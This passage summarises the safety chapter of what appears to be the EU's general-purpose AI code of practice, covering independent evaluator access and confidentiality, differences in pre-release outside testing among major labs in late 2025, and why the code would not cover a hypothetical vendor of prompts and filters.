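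Companies that sign the safety chapter must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. A company can skip this assessment if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

Evaluators must get enough time, computing power and staff support, as well as information such as the system prompt and earlier test results. Adequate access can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's replies without the evaluators' permission.

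Outside testing varied widely among the models the institute compared in late 2025. The longest continuous access before release was two to three weeks for OpenAI's testers, three to five weeks for Google DeepMind's, and more than five weeks for xAI's. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI named its testers. The institute found no mention of outside testing for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models.

The code wouldn't apply to the invented vendor, because the vendor sells prompts and filters for other companies' models and doesn't provide a general-purpose model. An evaluator hired by one of those companies would assess its model, but would have no duty to test the prompts and filters that the vendor's customers add to it.
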